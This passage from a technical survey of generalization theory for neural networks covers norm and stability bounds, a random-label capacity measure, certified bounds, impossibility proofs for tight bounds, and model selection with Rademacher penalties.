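The growth comes from the weights. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. If the five layers contribute equally to the product, each layer's norm grows like n^0.2. Neyshabur's bound divides the distance by these norms, which leaves a ratio that grows like n^0.2. Multiplying this ratio by the product of the norms and dividing by √n gives n^(1 + 0.2 − 0.5), or n^0.7, close to the measured rate.

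A larger margin threshold did not stop the bounds from growing with n. Measuring distance from the center of the region that training reaches, instead of from the starting weights, would not help either, because two runs from the same starting weights on different samples also ended further apart as n grew. With a squared-error loss, the distance from the starting weights still increased with n.

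Kernel machines show similar growth, but Belkin and colleagues traced it to noisy labels, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter added no noise. Their result depends on the training settings; for example, the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence itself and prove that it fails in some constructed problems.

### Whether the measures track test error

To rank models, a measure only has to rise and fall with the test error. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues tested whether more than 40 measures do this, most of them based on norms or on the flatness of the loss around the trained weights. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, the study varied common training settings and the width and depth of one type of convolutional network, and reported average performance. It did not systematically vary the dataset or the number of training examples.

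For several norm-based bounds, networks with higher bounds tended to have lower test error. Galanti and colleagues suggest that the loss function may explain this. Jiang and colleagues used cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the weights to grow after the network has fitted every training label.

In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues found that a measure can follow the test error well when one training setting changes and fail badly when another does, and argued that averages hide these failures. For example, a measure that moves in the right direction for nine settings and in the wrong direction for the tenth is right 90% of the time, but it is always wrong for a developer who is tuning the tenth. They therefore judged measures by their worst performance across different kinds of change.

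Zhang and Louis examined how much measures change when the test error barely does, for example by comparing path norms at different learning rates. They also tracked the path norm of ResNet-50 during training on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm slowly fell after the network had fitted every training label. With Adam at the same learning rate, it rose from about 0.01 to 1 during training and was still rising after the network had fitted every label. The final test errors were similar.

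Changing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 also reversed the effect of wrong labels on the path norm, so a developer could conclude that noisy data raise it or lower it, depending on an incidental setting.

Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to the optimizer when different optimizers find different functions, but they also give an example in which the function stays exactly the same. In networks with normalization layers, the overall scale of most weights does not affect the output. They prove that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same predictions at every step as a matched run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay varies over time. The weights can be far larger in the second run, so a bound that uses their raw size can be orders of magnitude higher for identical predictions.

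They also score each measure by how much it varies among runs with nearly the same test error. Path norms, spectral distances and several other measures vary widely, while measures based on the number of parameters hardly vary. But a measure that hardly varies can still be useless. For example, the parameter count stays the same when random labels replace the real ones, although the test error on CIFAR-10 rises to 90%.

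### A practical stand-in for Rademacher complexity

Becker and colleagues offer a measure that doesn't use weight norms. They add an output layer that predicts random labels from a network's internal features. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with its real labels and also assigned each image one of 100,000 random labels. By the end of training, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, compared with 0.001% for guessing. Training this layer did not affect the rest of the network, so normal training had produced features that identify individual images.

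The extra layer is large, so it might have memorized the labels without help from the network. To check this, Becker and colleagues froze the network at different stages of training and trained a new layer each time. With the network's initial random weights, the layer could not learn the random labels. It also did poorly on features from the transformer's first block, but much better on features from later blocks.

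The measure changes with capacity as expected. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, which trains the network toward less confident answers, all lowered random-label accuracy. On CIFAR-100, wider networks reached higher random-label accuracy, up to 100%. Across widths, the measure correlated strongly with the accuracy of the same networks trained entirely on random labels, a quantity much closer to the definition of Rademacher complexity.

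However, the extra layer's accuracy on random labels is not a valid penalty for a generalization bound, because the layer uses the features of one network trained on real labels instead of searching a whole function class for the best fit. The accuracy also depends on the number of different random labels, because each one adds weights to the layer. With too few weights, the layer fails to fit the labels even if the network has memorized the images.

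Becker and colleagues compared the random-label accuracy of each CIFAR-100 image with its Feldman memorization score and found a correlation of only 0.08. Repeated estimates of random-label accuracy had a correlation of about 0.9, so random noise does not explain the low correlation between the two measures. The memorization score is high only if a network cannot predict an image's label from the rest of the training set. Random-label accuracy is high if the network's features distinguish the image from others, even when its real label is easy to predict.

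The penalty on random-label accuracy also had different effects on mislabeled and rare images. When 10% of the ImageNet images were given random labels, the penalty made the network fit fewer of these labels but still fit most of the correct ones, and test accuracy improved. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowers accuracy, partly because some test images also appear in the training set. It lowered accuracy less on a version of the dataset without these duplicates.

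### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

For convex losses, the stability bound for gradient descent grows in proportion to the sum of the step sizes, because a step on the same loss function never moves two runs further apart. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and where it curves downward, gradient steps can move two nearby runs further apart.

To see how quickly this can happen, let c be an upper limit on the curvature of the loss, G the longest possible gradient and η the step size. On a shared example, a step can multiply the distance between the runs by at most 1 + ηc. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example on which the two training sets differ, which adds at most 2ηG. After T steps, the expected distance is at most

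(2G/(cn)) × ((1 + ηc)^T − 1)

The loss changes by at most G times this distance. With G = c = 1, η = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, this bound on the expected change exceeds 1 after about 1,020 steps, which is 2% of a pass through the data if each step uses one example. For a convex loss with the same numbers, the bound after 1,020 steps is 0.04 percentage points.

Hardt, Recht and Singer avoided exponential growth by shrinking the step size to a/(ct) at step t, for a constant a. Their bound is then of order T^(a/(1+a))/n. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of SGD*, improved this to T^a/n^(1+a) over a wide range of T and proved a lower bound of the same order. With a = 0.5, 50,000 examples and 100 passes through the data, the new bound is about 17 times smaller, ignoring constants.

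| Loss | Step size | Order of the stability bound after T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Convex with a minimum curvature, as in ridge regression | Constant | 1/n |
| Convex | Constant | T/n |
| Not convex | a/(ct) | T^a/n^(1+a) |
| Not convex | Constant | Exponential in T |

*Stability of SGD* shows that none of these growth rates can be improved without further assumptions. The third row is also far from normal practice, because its step sizes shrink so fast that the first 5 million add up to only 16 times the first one.

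For the exponential case, the lower bound comes from a loss that curves downward along the direction in which the two versions of the replaced example differ. Both versions are orthogonal to every other training example, so no other example pulls the two runs back together. The result rules out a better general theorem, but real data need not have this structure, so it does not show that ordinary networks are this unstable.

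A bound can also average over the data distribution instead of covering the worst case. Kuzborskij and Lampert proved such a bound in 2018. *Stability of SGD* improves it but leaves open whether the improved bound is tight.

### Certified stability bounds

A developer can try to calculate how much one particular training run could have changed if the training data had been different, instead of proving a theorem for all datasets. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) does this with Abstract Gradient Training. At each step, this method computes an interval for every weight, wide enough to contain the weight's value for any training set that differs from the real one in at most k examples.

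After training, passing a separate validation example through the network using the intervals gives the lowest and highest possible loss on that example. The difference is an upper bound on how much replacing k training examples could have changed that loss.

This gives the stability for one training set, but the expected generalization gap is an average over training sets. To connect the two, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker calculate the stability for datasets that differ from the real one in k examples, and multiply each result by exp(−k/√n). The largest product changes little when one example changes, so McDiarmid's inequality, applied to its logarithm, limits its average over training sets. At 95% confidence, this step multiplies the bound by about 3.9.

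The experiments on images and text used 500 training examples and a small network, usually with 16 hidden units. For MNIST, the network classified digits as odd or even from 50 features of each image. For ImageNet, it separated five animal classes from five vehicle classes using features from a frozen ResNet-18. Calculating a bound from 100 values of k took two to four seconds.

The certified bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than those calculated from Hardt, Recht and Singer's theorem. They were also competitive with numerical estimates that have no guarantee. One such estimate, based on Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound, repeatedly fell below the true gap. The certified bounds became looser with more layers, because the intervals widen as they pass through the network. Limiting the size of the gradients during training made the bounds tighter.

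The bound is tighter than earlier ones but can still be loose, because the method has to allow for the chance that the validation examples are unrepresentative. With 500 validation examples and 100 values of k, this allowance is 3.9% of the loss range, which is the difference between the lowest and highest loss that the certificate permits for any training set. The method multiplies this allowance by 3.9, so the bound on the gap can't fall below about 15% of the loss range, however stable the training is. With 1,000 validation examples, the minimum is about 7.5%.

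The main guarantee also concerns the average gap over training sets, not the gap of the model the developer trained. A version for the trained model multiplies the worst-case certified change in loss by about 56 when n is 500. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker describe that version as considerably looser.

### Language models

Two of these studies include language models. Becker and colleagues applied their measure to RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model from 2019, which they trained to classify questions and answers by topic. Random-label accuracy was highest at the seventh layer. Penalizing random-label accuracy reduced memorization in every layer but did not improve test accuracy.

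Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker calculated certified bounds for classifiers that detect hate speech in tweets. The classifiers used the outputs of three newer but small language models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The language models' weights stayed frozen, so the bounds cover only the training of the small classifier on 500 tweets. Neither study includes a generalization bound for all the weights of a large language model.

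## Proofs that some kinds of bound cannot be tight

Most bounds that researchers have computed for neural networks are loose or vacuous. Sharper proofs might tighten some of them, but theorists have shown that certain kinds of bound cannot be tight in every case. These limits depend on what the bound may use, such as the class of functions, the trained model, the training sample or the algorithm.

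### Uniform convergence over the algorithm's own outputs

Shrinking the class can tighten a uniform convergence bound. The smallest class that could work contains only the functions the algorithm is likely to return on data from the actual distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that even this class can give a vacuous bound.

Nagarajan and Kolter define the bound using a collection of training sets with a total probability of at least 1 − δ, and the class of functions that the algorithm returns on them. The bound is the largest absolute difference between true error and training error for any function in the class on any training set in the collection, and they use the collection that makes this difference smallest. Even with that collection, the maximum covers functions paired with training sets that did not produce them.

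In their example, each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part has D features, each an independent Gaussian with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. The algorithm starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step per example, which adds y times the input to the weights. After all n examples, the signal weights are 2nu, and the noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by its label.

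On any input, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the output, which favors the correct label. On a fresh input, the noise weights add a random number with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). If D = 1,024n, the standard deviation is about 1, and the noise outweighs the signal with probability about 0.003%. On a training example, the noise weights include that example's own noise part, which adds about 32y and brings the output to about 36y, so the training error is zero.

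Reversing the sign of the noise part of every training input, while keeping the signal parts and labels, gives a training set exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. On each reversed example, however, the noise weights add about −32y, which outweighs the signal's 4y, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

This happens for every choice of collection. If δ is at most 1/4, the training sets outside the collection have a total probability of at most 1/4, and so do their reversed versions. With probability at least 1/2, then, a training set and its reversed version are both in the collection. The class therefore contains a classifier with a true error of about 0.003%, and the collection contains a training set on which that classifier is always wrong, so the uniform convergence bound is above 99.9%.

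The norm bound for linear classifiers is no better here. The weights have length B = 6√n, the inputs have length R ≈ 5.7 and the margin is γ = 36, so the penalty 2BR/(γ√n) is about 189% for every n.

Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same behavior experimentally in a neural network. Their inputs had 1,000 features and lay on two spheres, one per class, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, and the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The new training set has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it.

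Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that stochastic gradient descent gives large networks a decision boundary that is simple overall but has small fluctuations near the training examples. The fluctuations hardly affect predictions on fresh inputs, but they prevent uniform convergence from giving a tight bound. Their results do not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

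### One-sided bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter's proof relies on a classifier that predicts well on new data but badly on one particular training set. Bartlett and Long object that a guarantee of good accuracy doesn't need to exclude this case, only to show that inaccurate functions seldom fit the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, but they argue that existing techniques are two-sided in effect, including PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern a random choice among many models.

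A one-sided bound limits only how far the true error can exceed the training error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that a small one-sided bound always exists for an accurate algorithm. If the function class contains only what the algorithm learns from training sets on which it does well, every function in the class has low true error. Such a bound doesn't explain the algorithm's accuracy, because choosing those training sets requires knowing that the algorithm is accurate.

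*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) proves that one-sided bounds also fail in two settings similar to Nagarajan and Kolter's, one linear and one nonlinear, under slightly stronger assumptions. Some extra assumption is necessary because of the trivial bound that Zhou and colleagues describe. The paper also uses a new kind of margin bound to prove that, if the signal is strong enough, any classifier whose margin is nearly the largest possible has almost no test error. A classifier with half the largest margin may still do very badly. Classical margin bounds cannot reproduce this sharp difference because they improve only gradually with the margin.

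### Replacing the model with a simpler one

Another reply keeps two-sided uniform convergence but applies it to a different model. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the trained model h with a surrogate Q, a related model that is easier to analyze. The expected generalization gap of h is the sum of three terms:

E[L(h) − L_S(h)] = E[L(h) − L(Q)] + E[L(Q) − L_S(Q)] + E[L_S(Q) − L_S(h)]

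Uniform convergence can bound the middle term, the surrogate's own generalization gap, if the surrogates form a simple enough class. The other two terms are the differences between the two models in true error and in training error, and bounding them requires a separate argument.

Negrea and colleagues' main example is the least-norm interpolant, the shortest weight vector that fits noisy linear regression data exactly. When overfitting is benign, the gap between its test and training error approaches σ², the variance of the label noise. They prove that a two-sided bound on this gap that holds for all the vector's likely values stays above 1.5σ², so it cannot show that the test error approaches σ².

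Their surrogate is the shortest vector that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Its training error on the noisy labels is about σ², and fitting the noise raises the true error only slightly above the surrogate's. The surrogate's generalization gap shrinks to zero uniformly over its class. Adding the three terms gives essentially the same bound on the true error that Bartlett and colleagues derived directly.

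This surrogate requires noise-free labels, so nobody can compute it in practice. Uniform convergence explains only the middle term, and the argument that fitted noise does little harm comes from Bartlett and colleagues' analysis.

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) makes the idea computable by choosing a surrogate that already has a tight bound and measuring how much it disagrees with the original model on unlabeled data. The true classification errors of two models differ by at most the probability that their answers differ. If the surrogate has a bound of 5% and the models disagree on 2% of inputs, the original model's true error is at most 7%, plus an allowance for sampling.

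### Counting only predictors with zero training error

Zhou and colleagues studied the same regression problem with a few strong features and a huge number of weak "junk" features. They first considered all weight vectors no longer than the least-norm interpolant. The largest gap in this class goes to infinity as n grows. It is roughly the product of the interpolant's squared length, which grows like n/λ, and the error in the estimated covariance, which shrinks only like √(λ/n), where λ is the total variance of the junk features. The gap therefore grows like √(n/λ).

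They then proved that a two-sided bound over the algorithm's likely outputs is at least 3σ². The proof uses the same reversal as Nagarajan and Kolter's. When the labels are pure noise and every feature is junk, a vector that fits the labels after the signs of all the features are reversed predicts −y on each original input with label y. Its average squared error on the original training set is 4σ², although its true error is close to σ². The result also covers many other algorithms that fit the data exactly, including one that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

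Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only weight vectors that fit the actual training set exactly, which excludes the vector with a training error of 4σ². Neither a small norm nor an exact fit is enough to guarantee good prediction here, but the two together are. As the data grow, the largest true error among exact fits at most α times as long as the shortest one approaches α²σ². This limit is σ² for the shortest vector, which is the correct value, and 1.21σ² for vectors up to 10% longer.

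*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extended this result to any class of linear functions when the inputs are Gaussian. Its bound depends on the class's Gaussian width, which is the average, over random Gaussian inputs, of the largest output any function in the class gives. For weight vectors of length at most B, the bound on the true error is about B² times the average squared length of an input, divided by n. For the least-norm interpolant this again approaches σ². Limiting the sum of absolute weights instead of the length gave a new proof that the interpolant with the smallest such sum can also approach the best possible error.

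These results show that uniform convergence can explain interpolation in some linear problems. But Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, conclude that it remains unclear whether such explanations apply to practical neural networks, and cite both negative results and positive indications. Sutherland also co-authored both papers on exact fits.

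### Bounds that use only the trained model

Some bounds depend only on the trained model h, the sample size n and the confidence level δ, such as a formula that combines the norm of the weights with n. Bartlett and Long proved that such bounds must sometimes be loose, even when they are derived without uniform convergence.

The theorem concerns a formula ε(h, n, δ) that bounds the excess error over the Bayes-optimal predictor for every distribution whose inputs and labels have a standard scale and no heavy tails. The formula must also satisfy the mild condition that increasing the sample size by a factor of up to two raises its value by at most a constant factor. Bartlett and Long construct distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the excess error of the least-norm interpolant is at most a constant times 1/√n, with high probability. For most values of n, however, the formula exceeds a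 fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

The proof compares two distributions, P and Q, that produce the same trained models. For n = 50,000, it constructs Q by drawing 100,000 inputs from a Gaussian distribution once and keeping them fixed. Each example from Q is one of these inputs, chosen at random, with fresh noise in its label. A sample of about 69,000 examples contains each input with probability 1/2, so it has about 50,000 distinct inputs, some with several different labels. The least-norm solution fits the average label at each distinct input, so merging repeated inputs into one example with the averaged label does not change the solution.

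Each example from P has a new Gaussian input and a label that is the average of a random number of noisy labels. That number has the same distribution as the number of labels averaged in each merged example from Q. A sample of about 50,000 examples from P therefore has the same distribution as a merged sample from Q, and the trained models have the same distribution too.

The true errors under P and Q are very different. Under P, a new input almost never coincides with a training input, and overfitting is benign. Under Q, about 35% of new examples have an input that occurred exactly once in the sample. For these examples the model predicts the noisy training label, so its squared error averages 2σ², the mean squared difference between two independent noisy labels. The best predictor's squared error averages σ². The excess error under Q is therefore at least 0.35σ², however large n is.

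A formula that is valid for Q must be at least 0.35σ² for most of these models at a sample size of 69,000. The mild condition implies that it can't be much smaller at a sample size of 50,000, where the same models come from P and have almost no excess error.

The sample is enough to distinguish P from Q, because a sample of 69,000 from Q contains about 12,000 inputs that occur exactly twice, while a sample from P contains none. A bound that counts repeats, as the Good–Turing estimate does, could use this difference, and the theorem does not rule out such a bound. The theorem also does not contradict the guarantee of Koehler and colleagues, which covers only Gaussian inputs and so need not hold for Q.

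### Bounds that also use the training sample

Even a bound computed from the whole sample cannot always be tight if it does not depend on the algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues study estimators, which are meant to approximate the true error rather than only bound it from above. A bound that is always tight would be such an estimator, so limits on estimators also apply to tight bounds.

In the ten-input example with five training examples and the class of all 1,024 labelings, one learner returns a random labeling that fits the five examples, and its true error is 29.5% on average. Another learner returns one fixed labeling whenever that labeling fits the examples. If the fixed labeling happens to be the secret list, this learner's true error is 0.

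The secret list is random, so in both cases the returned labeling looks like a random one that fits the sample. An estimator that uses only the sample and the returned labeling therefore cannot distinguish the two learners. An estimate near 0 is about 29.5 points too low for the learner that guesses, and an estimate of 29.5% is 29.5 points too high for the lucky one. Any such estimator has an average error of about 15 points or more for at least one of them. A valid upper bound has to allow for the learner that guesses, so it must be loose for the lucky one.

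The theorem generalizes this to any class of large VC dimension d. With n ≤ d/2 training examples, every estimator is off by at least about (d − n)/(4d) in roughly half of cases for at least one of the two kinds of learner. This lower bound is 12.5 percentage points when n = d/2 and approaches 25 points as n becomes small relative to d.

The result covers any bound, such as the empirical Rademacher bound, that depends only on the sample, the trained model and the class. Gastpar and colleagues think it also covers many norm-based and PAC-Bayes bounds for large networks, but acknowledge that others may disagree. They also note that it doesn't prove that any specific bound is loose for a specific algorithm and distribution.

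The theorem averages over all possible labelings, almost all of which have no pattern. Real labels do have patterns, and a bound based on the right kind of pattern could be tight for them, but the data alone cannot determine which kind that is. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Both x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, calculated modulo 19, fit these values, but at 0 they give 0 and 9. Each belongs to a class of 361 similar functions, so a penalty based on class size is the same for both.

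### Bounds that also use the algorithm

An estimator with a full description of the algorithm could distinguish the two learners in the ten-input example. But Gastpar and colleagues show that if no algorithm can learn every function in a class from n examples, an algorithm that learns some of those functions well can't have a bound that is tight for all of them, even if the bound uses that description.

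A clear example uses arithmetic modulo 11. Each input is a list of d integers from 0 to 10, and the label is a weighted sum of them modulo 11, with unknown weights. Two different sets of weights give the same label on exactly 1/11 of all inputs, so a learner's true error is either 0 or 10/11. Suppose the learner has n examples, with n less than d, and prefers weights that use only the first n integers in the list.

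If the label depends only on the first n numbers, the learner usually finds the right weights. If the label also depends on the other numbers, then for about 90% of samples some weights on the first n numbers still fit every example, because n random examples usually give n independent equations with n unknowns. The learner then has zero training error but a true error of 10/11. The sample and the description of the algorithm are the same in both cases.

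Gastpar and colleagues prove that no estimator can be within 0.45 of the true error with a probability above 60% on every problem of this kind. Choosing between 0 and 10/11 by coin flip would succeed half of the time. With two labels instead of 11, the functions are parities, which give 1 if an odd number of selected bits are 1. In that case, for deterministic learners and at least six examples, every estimator is off by at least 1/4 with a probability of at least 32% on some problem.

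Neural networks can represent parities, and some specially designed architectures provably learn a suitable subset of them with stochastic gradient descent. But parities are unusual because changing a single relevant bit always changes the label. The theorem doesn't show that a network trained on photographs has the same problem.

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes more generally which learners have this problem. Its theorem concerns a set F of about 2ⁿ functions, any two of which agree on about half of all inputs, and a learner that returns a function in F that fits the sample whenever one exists. For a suitable collection of problems, any estimate of such a learner's true error is off by at least nearly 1/4 with probability at least 16%.

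A rough calculation shows where these numbers come from. Suppose the true labels follow a function in F. Each of the other functions fits n examples with probability about 1/2ⁿ, so on average one wrong function fits. If the functions behave like random labelings, exactly one wrong function fits with probability about 37%. The learner is then equally likely to have returned the right function, with error 0, or the wrong one, with error about 1/2. Any estimate of the error differs from at least one of these values by about 1/4 or more, so it is off by that much in at least half of these cases, or about 18% of all samples.

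Such learners are unstable. Removing one example can allow another function to fit the remaining examples, and if the learner switches to it, about half of its predictions change.

Another version of the theorem applies to every class with a large enough VC dimension d and gives an error of at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6, but only if n is at most √d/10. With 50,000 examples, d would have to be at least 250 billion, far more than the VC dimension of the networks in the random-label experiments. Gastpar and colleagues leave open what happens when n is between √d and d.

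### Stability as a sufficient condition

The 2025 paper also proves that if an algorithm is stable enough on a given collection of problems, a tight bound exists for it on those problems. The required form of stability is remove-multiple loss stability, which means roughly that removing several training examples barely changes the model's loss.

Suppose we remove 1,000 of 50,000 examples, retrain, and test the new model on the removed examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error is within 4.3 percentage points of the new model's true error with 95% probability. If removing the examples changes the true error by at most 1 point, the measured error is within 5.3 points of the original model's true error with the same probability. Kearns and Ron found that stability of the true error is not enough to make the leave-one-out error accurate, but the leave-one-out error combines tests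 of many models, whereas here all 1,000 removed examples test the same model.

A tight bound can therefore exist even when the training error is useless as an estimate of the true error. For example, the rule that stores the training labels and predicts plus elsewhere had a training error of 0 and a true error of 30%. Removing examples from the training set hardly changes the rule's true error, so testing on the removed examples estimates it accurately.

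Stability is sufficient for a tight bound but may not be necessary. By the paper's criterion, which *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (2026) also recounts, a tight bound exists exactly when the true error has a small conditional variance given the sample. The problems that could have produced the sample must all give the learner nearly the same true error. In the rough calculation for the set F, the true error was equally likely to be 0 or 1/2, so its standard deviation was 1/4 and no tight bound could exist. If a learner guesses the labels of thousands of unseen inputs, its error varies by less than a percentage point, so it has a tight bound even though it predicts badly.

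The 2026 paper instead measures the variance, across training sets, of the algorithm's output distribution over models. This variance doesn't depend on the loss or on how the weights are written, so it avoids the problem that rescaling a network's weights can change a norm bound. But it can be large even if all the models have the same true error, so it can miss cases where a tight bound exists.

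### Where stability fails to explain good predictions

Some algorithms predict well without being stable to changes in their training examples. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) studies convex problems in which stochastic gradient descent uses each of n training examples exactly once. A classical proof shows that its true loss exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times 1/√n. The paper constructs problems in which the training loss nevertheless stays above the true loss by a constant, however large n is.

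The gap is so large that the algorithm can't be stable on its own examples. Hardt, Recht and Singer's stability theorem does not apply, because it requires smooth losses. Any bound that adds a positive penalty to the training loss is also too high by at least a constant.

The classical proof works because each example is new to the algorithm when it is used. The loss on that example is therefore an unbiased estimate of the current weights' true loss, and averaging over all the steps gives the result. The training loss of the final solution is not an unbiased estimate of its true loss. If the algorithm draws its examples at random with replacement, the problem disappears, although some examples then occur more than once.

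This example is compatible with the positive theorem of Gastpar and colleagues. The true loss is close to its minimum with or without a few examples, so testing on removed examples would still work. But stability on the training examples fails, and that stability connects the training loss to the true loss.

Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, tries to identify when stability explains good predictions and when it does not. The paper tracks the distance between the predictions of two training runs whose data differ in one example. If each step multiplies this distance by at most a < 1 and adds at most b, the final distance is at most b/(1 − a), which is 0.01 for a = 0.99 and b = 0.0001. Katende proves that a small bound of this kind implies a small expected generalization gap, and argues that in some cases of benign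 overfitting no such bound can be small.

The second claim is weak evidence about stability in general. The paper only sketches the proof, and the measure takes the worst case over all possible replacement examples. Like uniform stability, the measure can't be small for a rule that fits any labels exactly, even one that predicts well, so the paper's positive theorem gives no useful bound for such rules. Katende also reports experiments in which the measure tracked differences in generalization between optimizers and step sizes, but they don't establish that stability caused those differences.

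Theorists have proved less about the stability of deep networks. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) considers networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights, and links their stability to containing a smaller stable network and having low-rank weight matrices. If the stability parameter shrinks like 1/n^α, the generalization gap goes to zero for any positive α, but the paper's bound on the variance of the trained network's predictions goes to zero only if α is above 1/2. A developer would still need to check that a trained network satisfies the conditions for stability.

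### What each result excludes

In the table, d is the VC dimension and β′ is the uniform stability under replacement of one example. The row for uniform stability gives Liu and Lu's lower bound from the section on leave-one-out stability.

| What the bound uses | What is impossible | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided uniform convergence over the algorithm's likely outputs (Nagarajan and Kolter; Zhou and colleagues) | An informative bound for certain accurate linear classifiers, or a bound near σ² for the least-norm interpolant | Surrogate models; uniform convergence over exact fits only |
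| Trained model, n and δ (Bartlett and Long) | A bound that always shrinks along with the least-norm interpolant's excess error | Bounds that use the sample; bounds that assume Gaussian inputs |
| Sample, trained model and class (Gastpar and colleagues, 2023) | Accuracy better than about 1/8 for all algorithms and distributions when n is at most d/2 | Bounds with assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm |
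| Sample and algorithm (Gastpar and colleagues, 2025) | Accuracy better than about 1/4 for certain unstable learners | Algorithms with enough loss stability |
| β′, n and the range of the loss (Liu and Lu) | A bound of smaller order than β′ + 1/√n | Bounds that use other properties of the algorithm or the data |
| Training loss plus a positive penalty (Koren and colleagues) | A tight bound for one-pass stochastic gradient descent on certain convex problems | The classical proof, which uses the loss on each example before training on it |

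## Choosing a model: bounds, leave-one-out error and held-out data

The impossibility proofs concern how tight a bound can be, but picking the best of several models only requires bounds that rank the models correctly. Whether loose bounds do so depends on how much their looseness varies between models.

### When looseness matters

Call the difference between a model's bound and its true error its slack. Suppose a developer picks the model with the lowest bound. Its bound is no higher than that of the truly best model, so

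true error of the pick − lowest true error ≤ slack of the best model − slack of the pick

Slack in the bound does no harm if every model has the same amount. Extra slack on poor models is also harmless, because it only makes them less likely to be selected. Selection goes wrong when the best model has much more slack than the others.

This tends to happen when the developer chooses how closely to fit the data, because the penalty rises with the ability to fit, whether or not a closer fit reduces the true error. In the two-frequency example, the Rademacher bound's slack grew by 49.5 points between storing no labels and storing all of them, while the true error fell by only 15.8 points. The stability bound for ridge regression fails in the same way. In the example where every input and label is 1, the training error plus penalty is 0.30 for λ = 1 and 0.45 for λ = 0.1. The bound therefore favors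 λ = 1, even though its squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.008 for λ = 0.1.

The slack varies less between candidates with similar capacity, such as linear classifiers with the same weight limit on different feature sets. Their penalties are about equal, so the ranking depends mainly on training error. As an extreme case, Suzuki and Wang (2025) prove in *Overfitting has a limitation* that one limit on the generalization gap holds for every model. It depends on the amount of data and on the Rényi entropy of the data distribution, which measures how evenly the distribution spreads its probability. Such a limit can help explain why random labels widen the gap, but it can't rank models, because adding the same number to every training error leaves their order unchanged. All interpolating models therefore tie.

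Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, prove a guarantee for choosing among classes of functions using any estimate of the true error that rarely falls far below it. The developer adds a small term to each class's estimate, which grows with the class's position in the list, and picks the class with the lowest total. On average, the result is nearly as good as the best trade-off between a class's penalty and the lowest error it can reach. The guarantee therefore depends on how good the error estimate is for the class with the best trade-off.

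### Experiments with Rademacher penalties

A fair test of a Rademacher penalty requires a problem in which a computer can find the exact best fit to random labels. Lozano used such a problem in *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*. The inputs are points between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates across 100 equal intervals. Random noise flips 20% of the training labels. Each class contains the functions that switch labels at most d times, and the task is to choose d.

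Lozano compared three methods on samples of 50 to 2,000 examples, averaging ten trials for each size. The first added a Rademacher penalty, computed from a single set of random label flips, to the training error. The second used a penalty from Vapnik based on the VC dimension. The third held out 10% of the examples and picked the function with the lowest error on them.

| Sample size | Rademacher penalty compared with Vapnik's | Rademacher penalty compared with held-out data |
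|---|---|---|
| 50 to 900 | Lower true error | About the same |
| 900 to 1,300 | Lower true error | Lower true error |
| 1,300 to 2,000 | About the same | Lower true error |

With 1,000 examples, Vapnik's penalty led to too few label switches, while the sum that used the Rademacher penalty was still lowest near the correct number. The comparison with the held-out method gives the Rademacher penalty some advantage, because the held-out method used only one split and never retrained on all the data. With 2,000 examples, it judged the candidates on 200 noisy labels.

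The penalty in this experiment was not a valid bound, because Lozano left out the confidence terms and the factor of 2 that comes from the ghost sample. Leaving out the confidence terms can't affect which class is chosen, since they are the same for every class, but leaving out the factor of 2 can. Fromont (2007), in *Model selection by bootstrap penalization for classification*, calls the factor of 2 "surely pessimistic" and found in simulations that a factor of about 1 works best. With that factor, the Rademacher penalty was often smaller than the largest generalization gap in the class, so it would have failed as a guarantee. It still selected well when the true function had many pieces, but a penalty based on randomly reweighted data did better when the function had only four.

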